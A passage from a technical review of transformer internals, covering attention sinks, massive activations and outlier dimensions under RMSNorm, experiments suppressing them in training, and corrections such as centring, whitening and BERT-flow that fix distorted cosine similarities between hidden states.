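| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

Extending the range from 1,024 to 4,096 made no difference, but leaving out the early positions removed most of the sinks. This is evidence against the view that sinks mainly limit mixing in long texts, because on that view a model trained only to predict tokens far into a text should need them most. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks help some heads concentrate on nearby tokens by absorbing attention that would otherwise go to distant ones. The fourth row also shows that huge activations do not guarantee sinks.

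*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, a theoretical paper from ICML 2026, argues that sinks and massive activations limit different kinds of mixing. Sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, as Barbero and colleagues proposed, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink and the ordinary tokens. In a causal model, where tokens cannot attend to later ones, information can pass from the sink at the first token to the other tokens but not back, and it must pass through the sink's value vector. If massive activations serve to make that vector harmless, deleting it should make them unnecessary. Consistent with this, the paper reports that removing the sink's value vector brought the sinks back even with massive activations completely suppressed.

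### Which came first in training

In a trained model, the massive activation precedes the sink, but during training the sink may cause the massive activation. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, show that when tokens cannot attend to later tokens, a sink concentrates gradients on the token that receives the attention. They interpret massive activations as a response to this concentration. RMSNorm makes that plausible because the gradient passing back through it is inversely proportional to the length of the input vector, so a vector 100 times longer gets a gradient 100 times smaller.

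The available training histories don't show whether massive activations or attention sinks emerge first. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that both had emerged in Pythia by about step 1,000, but the checkpoint before that was step 1.

### Why one long vector looks like compression

Many models have a "compression valley", a range of middle layers in which the hidden states of a text seem to occupy very few directions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a single massive activation is enough to produce one. Let $x_0$ be the hidden state of the token with the massive activation, and $x_1,\dots,x_{T-1}$ the hidden states of the other tokens.

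1. The total squared length is $M+R$, where $M=\lVert x_0\rVert^2$ and $R=\sum_{i\ge1}\lVert x_i\rVert^2$.
2. Along a direction $u$ of length 1, the vectors have a combined squared length of $\sum_i (x_i\cdot u)^2$. The largest value that any direction can reach is $\sigma_1^2$, the square of the largest singular value.
3. The direction of $x_0$ is one candidate. It captures all of $M$ and a share $\cos^2\theta_i$ of each other token's squared length, where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$.
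4. Let $\alpha$ be the share of $R$ captured in this way. The best direction does at least as well as this candidate, so

$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sigma_1^2}{M+R}\ge\frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}$$

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, one with a vector of length 3,000 and 999 with vectors of length 10. Then $M$ = 9,000,000 and $R$ = 99,900. Even if all the other vectors are perpendicular to the long one, so that $\alpha$ = 0, the long vector's direction accounts for 9,000,000/9,099,900 ≈ 98.9% of the total squared length.

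Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measure compression by the entropy of the shares $\sigma_j^2/(M+R)$. This entropy is the natural logarithm of the effective rank, computed here without subtracting the mean. In the example, the entropy is at most 0.14, compared with 6.9 if all 1,000 directions had equal shares, so the effective rank is at most 1.15. Only the ratio of $M$ to $R$ matters, and Gemma 7B reaches a high ratio by shrinking the ordinary tokens instead of enlarging the first one. The effect also weakens in longer sequences, and with 100,000 tokens of the same sizes, the guaranteed share drops to 47%.

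To test the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed only the first feed-forward block's output at the first token in Llama 3 8B.

| | Intact model | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the opening token's vector | About 100 times that of other tokens | Within a factor of 2 |
| Entropy | 0.02 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Heads with sinks | 85% to 100% | 0% |

(The entropy appears to be scaled from 0 to 1, although the paper also calls the unit bits.) In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations arise in several layers, and the compression disappeared only when Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues intervened in all of those layers. In some models, the sinks remained without the compression. A massive activation mathematically implies compression, but a sink also requires attention heads that have learned to use the activation.

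This compression doesn't show how similar the other 999 tokens are to one another. All their differences lie in the remaining 1.1% of the squared length only because the first token is so long. The bound would be the same if their vectors were identical or all at right angles to one another. Delisle and Tan's measurements without the first token suggest that the ordinary tokens of Llama-3.1-8B are well spread.

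Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues go further and propose that models mix information in the early layers, compress it in the middle ones and refine it at the end. As evidence, they note that classification and retrieval work best with vectors from 25% to 75% of the way through a model, where the compression is strongest. The sinks may well contribute to this result, because they limit how much information passes between ordinary tokens in those layers. But the low entropy cannot explain it unless the ordinary tokens are themselves compressed.

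## Whether models need their outliers

Setting a trained model's outliers to zero can ruin its predictions. This shows that the trained model depends on them, but a model trained without outliers might do the same work in another way. Attention sinks, for example, can arise in more than one way. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sinks of GPT-2-style models to three interacting parts: a learned bias in the queries, the first feed-forward block's transformation of the position vectors, and the structure of the key matrix. Architectures that lack any one of these parts still develop sinks.

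To find out whether models need outliers, researchers have to prevent them from forming during training. Two groups published such experiments in 2026. Qiu and colleagues argue that outliers are essential unless something else takes over their function, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that suppressing massive activations did not make their models worse.

### A volume control for the other coordinates

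When RMSNorm rescales a vector, one large coordinate shrinks all the others. Qiu and colleagues propose that models use this effect to scale down the other coordinates, and call it outlier-driven rescaling.

In an example hidden state with 2,048 coordinates, the width of their models, every coordinate except the outlier has size 1 and a gain of 1. The outlier has a gain of 0.006.

| Outlier in the residual stream | RMSNorm's divisor | Every other coordinate afterwards | Outlier afterwards, with its gain | Length of the whole output |
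|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.006 | 45.2 |
| 100 | 2.43 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 18.7 |
| 200 | 4.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 10.0 |

Doubling the outlier from 100 to 200 nearly halves the other coordinates, while the outlier's own contribution to the next block barely changes.

Qiu and colleagues prove a general version. Let $r$ be the size of the outlier divided by the length of the whole vector, $g_{\max}$ the largest gain, and $\epsilon g_{\max}$ an upper limit on the outlier's gain. The root mean square of the output's coordinates is then at most

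$$g_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\epsilon^2r^2}$$

The first term under the root is the other coordinates' share of the squared length, and the second is the outlier's contribution after the small gain scales it down. For an outlier of 100, $r$ = 0.91 and the limit is 0.41, as in the table.

An attention sink acts in the softmax much as an outlier dimension acts in normalization. Its large score shrinks the weights of all other tokens, and its short value vector, like the outlier's small gain, keeps its own contribution small.

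The small gains are good evidence that the outlier's direct contribution hardly matters. In a mixture-of-experts model with 24.6 billion parameters, most gains were close to 1, but the gain of coordinate 304, the outlier, fell as low as 0.004. The small gains do not show that the model benefits from the rescaling. If the outlier and the other coordinates kept the same proportions for every token, the model could get the same effect by lowering all its gains.

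Even a constant outlier is useful if the other coordinates vary in size. RMSNorm normally gives the same output for a token whose coordinates are all 1 and one whose coordinates are all 2. If both also have an outlier of 200, their ordinary coordinates come out as 0.22 and 0.41, so the next block still receives information about which vector was longer.

### Capping the values during training

Qiu and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. The standard model had a final loss of 1.964 and a largest activation of about 6,000. When they capped the values in the residual stream at 10 or 100, training diverged early. With a cap of 1,000, the loss spiked often and ended 0.006 higher, which is a 0.6% increase in perplexity.

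They repeated this with gated attention, the gating of head outputs from the previous section, which greatly reduces massive activations but leaves the outlier dimensions. The model could now train even with a cap of 10, which raised the loss by 0.003, while a cap of 1,000 raised it by 0.001. This suggests that the values that support attention sinks matter most for stability, while outlier dimensions contribute slightly to performance.

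However, capping a value normally also blocks the gradient that would pass back through it, so part of the damage may come from faulty training signals rather than from the missing outliers.

A gentler method weakens the amplification in the feed-forward layers by replacing SiLU with a sigmoid, which stays between 0 and 1. This reduced the largest activation to 1,300 and raised the loss by 0.011. In a model with gated attention, the same replacement lowered the loss by 0.002, so the sigmoid raised the loss only when the model had no other way to rescale its attention output.

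### Other ways to rescale

Bondarenko and colleagues had already proposed a modified softmax in 2023 to prevent outliers during training, so that models would lose less accuracy when run with low-precision numbers, according to *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* (Liao and Monz, 2024). Liao and Monz report an improved version that also works for models that predict the next token.

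Learnable sinks, the extra scores in GPT-OSS's attention heads, are another change to the softmax. Each head's learned score $b$ enters only the denominator, alongside the scores $s_k$ of the real tokens:

$$\text{weight}_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b}+\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

If ten tokens all score 0 and $b$ = 4.5, the denominator is about 100 and the ten weights add up to only 10%.

The rescaling hypothesis would explain why Qiu and colleagues found outlier dimensions but no massive activations in GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next. GPT-OSS has learnable sinks and Qwen3-Next has gated attention, but both still use RMSNorm. On its own, this comparison is only suggestive, because the two models differ from others in many ways. In a more controlled experiment, Qiu and colleagues replaced softmax attention with linear attention and found that the massive activations disappeared while the outlier dimensions stayed.

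They therefore designed two changes to RMSNorm. PreAffine multiplies each coordinate by a learned number before normalisation. In one model this multiplier reached 7.19, so a coordinate of 14 in the residual stream would enter the normalisation as about 100. The large value still has its effect in the normalisation, but the residual stream no longer has to contain it.

GatedNorm adds a gate after normalisation. If $y$ is RMSNorm's output, the next block receives

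$$y'=\sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1y)\big)\odot y$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. $W_1$ reduces $y$ to 16 numbers and $W_2$ expands them to full width again, which keeps the gate cheap. In the 2B model, the gates add 3.7 million parameters. (The paper calls this about 2% of the total, but it is 0.2%.)

| 2B model | Largest activation | Final loss |
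|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |
| Gated attention, GatedNorm and sigmoid feed-forward gate | 280 | 1.948 |

GatedNorm lowers the loss and shrinks the outliers, but the smaller outliers probably don't cause the lower loss. Qiu and colleagues also tried a version that computes only one number per token and so rescales all coordinates uniformly, as an outlier does. It reduced the outlier dimensions about as much as the full version, but the loss stayed close to that of the model without GatedNorm. This is some of their best evidence that outliers serve to rescale. It also suggests that the full GatedNorm improves the loss because it can adjust each coordinate separately, which an outlier can't do.

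The gains persisted in larger models that already had gated attention. Adding GatedNorm raised the average score on eleven benchmarks from 41.7 to 43.1 in a 7.4-billion-parameter model and from 52.7 to 54.8 in a 24.6-billion-parameter model. The score on one mathematics test rose from 53.9 to 62.7 in the larger model, which accounts for almost two-fifths of that model's average gain.

When Qiu and colleagues reduced the larger model's weights and activations to 4 bits, its score also fell least with GatedNorm, by 1.2 points, compared with 1.5 with gated attention alone and 2.8 with PreAffine. A low-precision model evidently still has to represent an outlier after it is moved from the residual stream into the normalisation step.

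### Removing the spikes from a 7B model

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. (The settings they list imply 10 billion, probably because the number of steps is missing a zero.) The table shows some of their runs. The threshold for a sink is again 30% of a head's attention, but here the sink can be at any position in the first half of the text.

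| Change | Perplexity | Heads with sinks | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich variant that normalises queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| One attention gate per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
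| Attention gate computed from the token embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |
| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

Sandwich normalisation applies a second RMSNorm to each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. With 4,096 coordinates and gains of 1, no block can add more than √4,096 = 64 to any coordinate. Reaching 3,818 would take at least 60 of the model's 64 blocks, all adding to the same coordinate with the same sign. Learned gains above 1 can raise this limit, but it is still harder for a single step-up block to create a massive activation.

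The attention sinks remained almost unchanged, so they do not require massive activations. The first token still served as the sink in the Dynamic Tanh model, through a different mechanism that Sun, Canziani and colleagues did not identify.

Smaller heads and gates both reduce sinks, as the previous section described, but they differ in how much they hurt performance. With smaller heads, perplexity was 10.7 even when the model had 512 heads to keep the total size of the attention blocks constant. Gating does not measurably hurt performance, provided that the gate depends on the current hidden state and each head has at least one gate of its own.

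*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* offers a theory of why gates and extra normalisation remove massive activations but largely preserve sinks. The theory fits the results for the sandwich models and the single gate per token, but not for the finer gates, which also removed most of the sinks.

Spike size was also a poor indicator of model quality. Training on twice as much data improved perplexity to 9.5 and halved the largest activation to 1,848.

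These perplexities are too coarse to rule out effects in the 7B models as small as those Qiu and colleagues measured with their caps. A difference of 0.1 at a perplexity of 10 corresponds to about 0.01 in loss, whereas a cap of 1,000 raised the loss by only 0.006. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also recorded only the largest activation, so their models may have kept outlier dimensions of moderate size, as Qwen3-Next did.

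Changing the optimiser can also remove large coordinates. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) measured the kurtosis of hidden states in GPT-2 models, a statistic that is 3 for a normal distribution and rises when a few values are extreme. Kurtosis was 140 after training with Adam and about 3 after training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), although the SGD model converged slowly and had the worst perplexity. This doesn't show whether models can do without rescaling, because a large component spread over many coordinates would raise RMSNorm's divisor just as much.

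### The disagreement over Dynamic Tanh

Dynamic Tanh is where the two groups contradict each other most directly. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, introduced it as a replacement for LayerNorm and RMSNorm:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x_i)=g_i\tanh(\alpha x_i)+b_i$$

Each layer learns one $\alpha$, plus a gain $g_i$ and a bias $b_i$ for every coordinate. With $\alpha$ = 0.2, the tanh turns a coordinate of 1 into 0.20 and a coordinate of 100 into 1.00. Raising the 100 to 200 changes neither value, so a large coordinate cannot shrink the others.

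Qiu and colleagues report a final loss of 2.216 with Dynamic Tanh, compared with 1.964 for the standard model. This gap of 0.252 means that perplexity is 29% higher. (They print 0.259, but that is the gap to the model with gated attention.) The same increase would have raised the 7B model's perplexity from 10.1 to 13.0, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured 10.0, a difference too large for rounding to explain.

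| | Qiu and colleagues | Sun, Canziani and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2B | 7B | 7B to 70B |
| Training tokens | 120B | 100B | 200B |
| Width | 2,048 | 4,096 | 4,096 and above |
| Learning rate with RMSNorm | 0.0043 | 0.0003 | Original Llama recipe |
| Learning rate with Dynamic Tanh | 0.0005, the only one of four that converged | No separate rate reported | Same as with RMSNorm |
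| Starting value of $\alpha$ | Not reported | Not reported | Tuned; 0.8 for attention and 0.2 elsewhere at 7B |
| Result with Dynamic Tanh | Loss higher by 0.252 | Perplexity 10.0 against 10.1 | Loss higher by 0.01 at 7B and 13B, equal at 34B and 70B |

The difference in learning rates probably explains much of the gap. The 2B model with RMSNorm trained at 8.6 times the rate that Dynamic Tanh could tolerate. Qiu and colleagues give no result for RMSNorm at the lower rate, so we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from slower learning. In the 7B experiments, cutting RMSNorm's rate to a quarter raised perplexity from 10.1 to 11.8, or 0.16 in loss, but raising it above 0.0003 brought almost no benefit. Dynamic Tanh also trained well at the lower end of RMSNorm's best rates, so being able to use higher rates gave RMSNorm little advantage at 7B.

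The starting value of $\alpha$ may have contributed. Zhu and colleagues found that image models need a smaller $\alpha$ to train stably at a higher learning rate. For language models with a width of 2,048, the best values were 1.0 for attention and 0.5, their default, elsewhere. If Qiu and colleagues used that default, it was close to the best values for an ordinary learning rate but may have been too large for the one they used.

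Zhu and colleagues also added a learned multiplier after the embeddings of their language models, and it is unclear whether either of the other groups did the same.

When Qiu and colleagues added gated attention to the Dynamic Tanh model, it trained stably at the standard learning rate, and its loss gap to the matching RMSNorm model fell to 0.084. Adding a second gate after each Dynamic Tanh reduced the gap to 0.018. This model's final loss of 1.969 was only 0.005 above that of the standard model, and its largest activation was 53 instead of 6,000.

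They attribute this to the gates restoring the rescaling that Dynamic Tanh had removed. That is plausible for RMSNorm but less so for attention. They list the plain Dynamic Tanh model as having no rescaling in its attention either, but its attention still uses softmax. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found sinks in 61% of heads in such a model. The attention gate may have helped in another way, such as by limiting the size of the attention output early in training.

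Zhu and colleagues think normalisation matters because it squashes extreme values. When they removed the tanh from a small image transformer and kept only the multiplication by $\alpha$, training diverged after reaching 58.5% accuracy, whereas the version with tanh reached 80.3%. They see extreme values as something the network has to limit, while Qiu and colleagues think the network uses them. Both could be true at different stages of training.

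### Dependence without necessity

Qiu's conference talk, *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, describes outliers as essential mechanisms for rescaling. The capping experiments support a narrower claim, that a standard transformer trained at a high learning rate becomes unstable or slightly worse if its outliers are suppressed without adding anything to replace them. The poor Dynamic Tanh result is weaker evidence, because that model had no normalisation at all and was trained at a much lower learning rate.

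Both groups provide several counterexamples to the claim that no model can do without massive activations. The sandwich and gated models have far smaller peaks than their baselines and perform at least as well. There is less evidence that models can do without outlier dimensions. It comes mainly from Qiu and colleagues, who show that GatedNorm removes the persistent large coordinate from their 24.6-billion-parameter model while improving its benchmark scores.

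It is harder to say whether a model also needs the rescaling itself. Results with GatedNorm cannot settle this, because GatedNorm provides rescaling by other means. The strongest evidence that models can do without rescaling at the normalisation layers comes from the plain Dynamic Tanh models of Zhu and colleagues. These match RMSNorm models at up to 70 billion parameters, even though their Dynamic Tanh layers transform each coordinate independently. However, they still have softmax attention, so they can still use attention sinks. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate why rescaling helps training.

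## Cosine similarity under distortion and how post-processing corrects it

Whether or not a model needs its large coordinates, they can distort any cosine similarity that researchers compute from its hidden states. Timkey and van Schijndel measured this distortion with the split of the cosine introduced earlier, in which coordinate $i$ contributes

$$C_i(u,v)=\frac{u_iv_i}{\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert}$$

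Suppose two vectors with 768 coordinates both have the value 50 in one coordinate. Their other 767 coordinates are unrelated, with a dot product of 0 and a squared length of 767 in each vector. The cosine is 2,500/(2,500 + 767) = 0.77, all of it from the shared coordinate. If the other coordinates were identical, the cosine would be 1, and if they were exact opposites, it would still be 0.53.

If that coordinate is 50 for every token and the rest of each vector has the same length, all cosines fall between 0.53 and 1, but the pairs stay in the same order. If the lengths differ, the order can change too. For example, doubling the other 767 coordinates in both vectors lowers the cosine to 2,500/5,568 = 0.45, although the two vectors are as unrelated as before.

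A coordinate that is 50 for half the tokens and −50 for the other half does more harm. Unrelated pairs then have a cosine of 0.77 or −0.77, depending only on whether the signs match.

### How much a few coordinates contribute

Timkey and van Schijndel ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through four models whose representations have 768 coordinates. They averaged each coordinate's contribution to cosine similarity over 500,000 random pairs of token representations. They then recalculated every cosine without the coordinates that contributed most and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. The table shows results for the layer with the highest average cosine in each model.

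| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Share from the top three | Variation explained without the top one | Without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 12% | 15% |

(The published figures for removing three and five coordinates are identical in all 52 transformer layers, so one set is probably a copying error.)

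In BERT, the other 767 coordinates barely affect which pairs count as similar. But a coordinate's share of the average cosine can differ from its share of the variation between pairs. In GPT-2, the top coordinate contributes 76% of the average, but removing it leaves most of the variation intact. In word2vec and GloVe, the two older word-embedding models in the comparison, no coordinate contributes more than 11% of the average.

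Timkey and van Schijndel concluded that anisotropy, in the sense of a high average cosine, comes from a few coordinates rather than the whole space. GPT-2's embedding layer is an exception in their own results. Its average cosine is 0.48, but the top three coordinates contribute only 16% of that, so the offset there must be spread over many coordinates.

They also repeated Ethayarajh's measurements without the five coordinates that contributed most. The average cosine was then at most 0.25 in every layer, apparently not counting GPT-2's embedding layer. Uses of the same word were consistently more similar than random pairs. Those coordinates therefore largely caused the very low self-similarity that Ethayarajh had found in GPT-2's last layer.

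The dominant coordinates often depend on a token's position or on whether it is punctuation. In layers 2 to 11, the average cosine between tokens at the start of a text was above 0.99 in GPT-2 and RoBERTa, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 for tokens elsewhere. RoBERTa normally starts each input with the same special token, which could explain its figure. GPT-2 does not, but its first tokens have massive activations, which make the vectors of different tokens point in nearly the same direction. Full stops also had distinctive values. A high cosine may therefore mean only that both tokens came first or that both were full stops.

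The coordinates that dominate the cosine in the final layer do not dominate the model's predictions. Removing a dominant coordinate often changed the predictions more than removing an ordinary one, but in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing one barely changed them. This could happen if the coordinate's unembedding entries are nearly the same for every token, because the coordinate would then raise all logits equally and leave the probabilities unchanged, however large it is.

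### Comparisons that cancel the offset

Subtracting one hidden state from another removes any offset $\mu$ they share, because $(a+\mu)-(b+\mu)=a-b$. A shared offset therefore does not affect Euclidean distance, which is the length of this difference. It also does not affect directions found by subtraction, such as the average hidden state for true statements minus the average for false ones. Mu and Viswanath's correction improved word analogies by only 0.4%, which they suggest is because solving an analogy such as "king − man + woman" already involves a subtraction.

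BERT's last layer fits this reasoning. Without the coordinate that contributed most to the cosine, the remaining cosines explained only 21% of the original variation. Without the coordinate with the highest variance, the remaining Euclidean distances explained 99%. This is what one would expect if the dominant coordinate is large but nearly constant. (The Euclidean figures for RoBERTa and XLNet exactly repeat the cosine figures, probably by mistake.)

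Subtraction does not remove the other distortions. A coordinate that is 50 for one token and −50 for another leaves a difference of 100, and a massive activation remains unless both tokens have the same one. Part of the offset can also remain if RMSNorm has already rescaled the vectors by different amounts. For example, dividing a shared value of 50 by 2 for one token and 2.5 for the other gives 25 and 20, which leaves a difference of 5.

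### Subtracting the mean

The mildest correction to the vectors themselves subtracts their average:

$$x'=x-\mu,\qquad \mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}x_j$$

This moves cloud A to the origin and lowers its average cosine from 0.9 to 0. It does not change cloud B, which is already centred. In the 768-coordinate example, it lowers the cosine from 0.77 to 0 if every token has the value 50, but leaves it at 0.77 if half the tokens have −50 instead.

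Subtracting the same vector from every member of a sample preserves the differences within that sample, but subtracting a different vector from each sample can erase differences between samples. For example, centring English and French texts separately removes any constant difference between the two languages. This helps when matching translations but makes it impossible to study that difference.

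Centring can itself distort cosine similarity when there are massive activations. Suppose each text has 128 tokens and its first token has a value of 2,500 in one coordinate, about the size of the largest activations in Llama 2 7B. All other values are about 0.2 in magnitude, and the model has 4,096 coordinates. The mean of the extreme coordinate is then 2,500/128 = 19.5, so centring gives every ordinary token a value near −19.5 there. This shared component adds 381 to each ordinary token's squared length, and the other coordinates add 164, so the average cosine between ordinary tokens rises from about 0 to 381/545 = 0.70. To avoid this, the mean should be computed without the extreme tokens, at the same layer and on the same kind of text as the vectors being compared.

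Centring also does not guarantee that the remaining similarities reflect meaning. Shravan centred the embedding tables of six recent models, from SmolLM2-135M to DeepSeek-V3, before looking for nearest neighbours. The neighbours of "run" were mostly the same word with a capital letter, a leading space or punctuation, and "running" and "ran" were missing from the top of the list.

### Standardising each coordinate

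Standardisation also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

All coordinates then have the same variance. In cloud B, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 30, and dividing by 30 makes the cloud round. In the version with values of 50 and −50, the large coordinate becomes 1 or −1. Two unrelated vectors that both had +50 now have a cosine of 1/768, or about 0.001.

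Standardisation works only if the large direction lies along a coordinate axis. Suppose we rotate cloud B so that its long direction is spread equally over all 100 coordinates. Each coordinate then has a variance of 9.99, so standardisation divides them all by the same number and PC1 still accounts for 90% of the variance. Standardisation suits transformers because training with Adam tends to concentrate large directions in single coordinates.

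Standardisation discards any information in the relative sizes of the coordinates. A coordinate that varies by only 0.01, perhaps because of rounding errors, counts as much as one that varies by 1. If a coordinate is constant, its standard deviation is 0 and one has to leave it out.

The sample matters here too. In the massive-activation example, including first tokens gives the extreme coordinate a standard deviation of about 220. Dividing by this shrinks the false offset of −19.5 to a harmless −0.09, but also nearly erases any real differences between ordinary tokens in that coordinate.

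Timkey and van Schijndel also tested Spearman's correlation, which needs no sample. It replaces each value with its rank among the coordinates of the same vector and then correlates the ranks. In the example, a shared value of 50 becomes a shared top rank and contributes only 0.004. An offset spread over many coordinates can still dominate the result because it puts the coordinates of every vector in a similar order.

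### Removing the strongest directions

Mu and Viswanath's method, All-but-the-Top, subtracts the mean and then removes the first $D$ principal components $u_1,\dots,u_D$ completely:

$$x'=(x-\mu)-\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(u_i\cdot(x-\mu)\big)\,u_i$$

(Their printed algorithm multiplies $u_i$ by its dot product with the original vector instead of the centred one. That would put part of the mean back with the opposite sign.)

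Mu and Viswanath recommend setting $D$ to about $d/100$, which is 1 for both clouds. Removing one component from cloud B deletes the long direction and leaves a round cloud in 99 dimensions. This works equally well on the rotated version, because principal components do not depend on the coordinate axes. In cloud A, no direction stands out after centring, so the method deletes an arbitrary one and loses about 1% of the variance.

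This procedure removes the strongest directions, whereas dimension reduction normally keeps them and discards the weakest. Mu and Viswanath justify it by observing that most words share the top components of word vectors, and that these components largely encode word frequency. But removing them also discards any other information they contain, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020) object in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*.

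Mu and Viswanath computed the components from the entire vocabulary. They contrast this with an earlier method that computed them from the sentences of the dataset under test. With that method, the top direction for a set of news headlines might encode whatever news articles have in common. A vocabulary also gives every word equal weight, whereas a sample of running text contains "the" thousands of times. For hidden states, the main danger is again that extreme tokens determine the components. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token of each text produces nearly all of PC1's variance, so removing PC1 mostly removes that token's direction and has little effect on the other tokens.

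### Whitening

Whitening gives all directions the same variance and removes all correlations. Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, applied it to sentence vectors from BERT. With the vectors written as rows, the procedure is:

1. Compute the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$.
2. Decompose the covariance matrix as $\Sigma=U\Lambda U^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are the principal components and $\Lambda$ contains their variances.
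3. Set $W=U\Lambda^{-1/2}$ and replace each vector with $x'=(x-\mu)W$.

The new covariance matrix, $W^\top\Sigma W$, is the identity. Whitening standardises the data along the principal components instead of the original coordinates. The table compares whitening with the milder corrections. The last column uses two unrelated vectors that both have +50, from a set in which half the tokens have −50.

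| Correction | Cloud A: average cosine | Cloud B: PC1 share | Rotated cloud B: PC1 share | Cosine of the example pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 90% | 90% | 0.77 |
| Subtract the mean | 0 | 90% | 90% | 0.77 |
| Standardise | 0 | 1% | 90% | 0.001 |
| Subtract the mean and remove PC1 | 0 | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Whiten | 0 | 1% | 1% | 0.001 |

Su, Cao and colleagues argue that the usual cosine formula is valid only in an orthonormal basis, and that anisotropic data suggest the basis is not orthonormal. But the formula gives the correct angle between any two vectors, so their argument is better understood as an assumption about meaning, namely that every direction of variation should count equally. Whitening is appropriate only if that assumption holds.

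That assumption can fail for weak directions. If a direction has a variance of 0.0001, whitening multiplies values along it by 100, including any noise. Su, Cao and colleagues therefore also tested a version that rescales the $k$ strongest directions to equal variance and drops the rest, for example keeping 256 of BERT-base's 768. All-but-the-Top instead deletes the strongest directions.

Whitening also needs a large sample. With only 769 vectors in 768 dimensions, it would normally make all the vectors equally distant from each other. Every pair would then have a cosine of −1/768, and all information about similarity would be lost. This effect fades as the sample grows, but the directions with the least variance remain hard to estimate.

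The sample should also resemble the texts being compared. Su, Cao and colleagues computed the statistics from two different samples. One contained all the sentences of the target dataset, including its test set but not the human ratings. The other was a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For BERT-base and BERT-large, the target sentences gave better results on four of seven datasets and worse on three, so a close match in content does not always outweigh a larger sample.

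It also matters whether the statistics describe tokens or whole texts. *Isotropic Representation Can Improve Dense Retrieval* (2022) tests both with BERT, whitening either token vectors or the pooled vector of a sequence. The covariance matrices of the two kinds of vector differ because averaging over tokens cancels much of the variation within a text but keeps what its tokens have in common.

Whitening is still in use. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) uses it to choose training examples, and some researchers whiten activations before training sparse autoencoders.

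### Curved maps and separate clusters

The methods so far are linear, apart from ranking. They can equalise variances but cannot fill gaps or straighten curved surfaces. Li and colleagues wanted a method that could, because they had found that BERT's embeddings of rare words lie farther apart than those of common words. They suspected that this leaves "holes" where a sentence vector has no clear meaning.

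Their method, BERT-flow, trains a small invertible network to turn each sentence vector $x$ into a vector $z$ so that the results follow a standard Gaussian distribution. BERT itself does not change. The network maximises the average of

$$\log p(z)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|$$

where $p$ is the density of the standard Gaussian. The first term is largest when all the points lie at the origin. The second prevents such a collapse, because it falls as the map compresses the space. If the map could only be linear, the best solution would be whitening, so a flow is a curved generalisation of whitening.

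Each step of the network must be easy to undo, so Li and colleagues split the vector into two parts, leave one part $a$ unchanged and add a learned function $g(a)$ to the other. Subtracting $g(a)$ reverses the step. They stack many such steps and shuffle the coordinates between them.

Li and colleagues emphasise that their flows are invertible and so discard no information, unlike the removal of principal components. Subtracting the mean, standardising and full whitening are normally invertible too. An invertible map can still distort similarities, since a sufficiently flexible one can move neighbours apart. Flows have far more parameters than a covariance matrix, so they depend even more on a suitable sample. Li and colleagues' flows scored higher when trained on the target sentences than on the inference collection for every dataset except SICK-R. They suggest that SICK-R is the exception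 because its creators also collected it for inference.

BERT-flow made cosine similarity depend less on shared wording. BERT's raw cosines had a correlation of −0.50 with edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sentence into the other. Human similarity ratings had a correlation of only −0.25 with edit distance, so BERT's cosines relied too much on shared wording. After the flow, the cosines' correlation with edit distance was −0.28.

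Another option is to centre each cluster separately, as Cai and colleagues did when they looked for isotropy within clusters. One first assigns every vector to a cluster $c$, for example with k-means, and then subtracts that cluster's mean:

$$x'=x-\mu_{c(x)}$$

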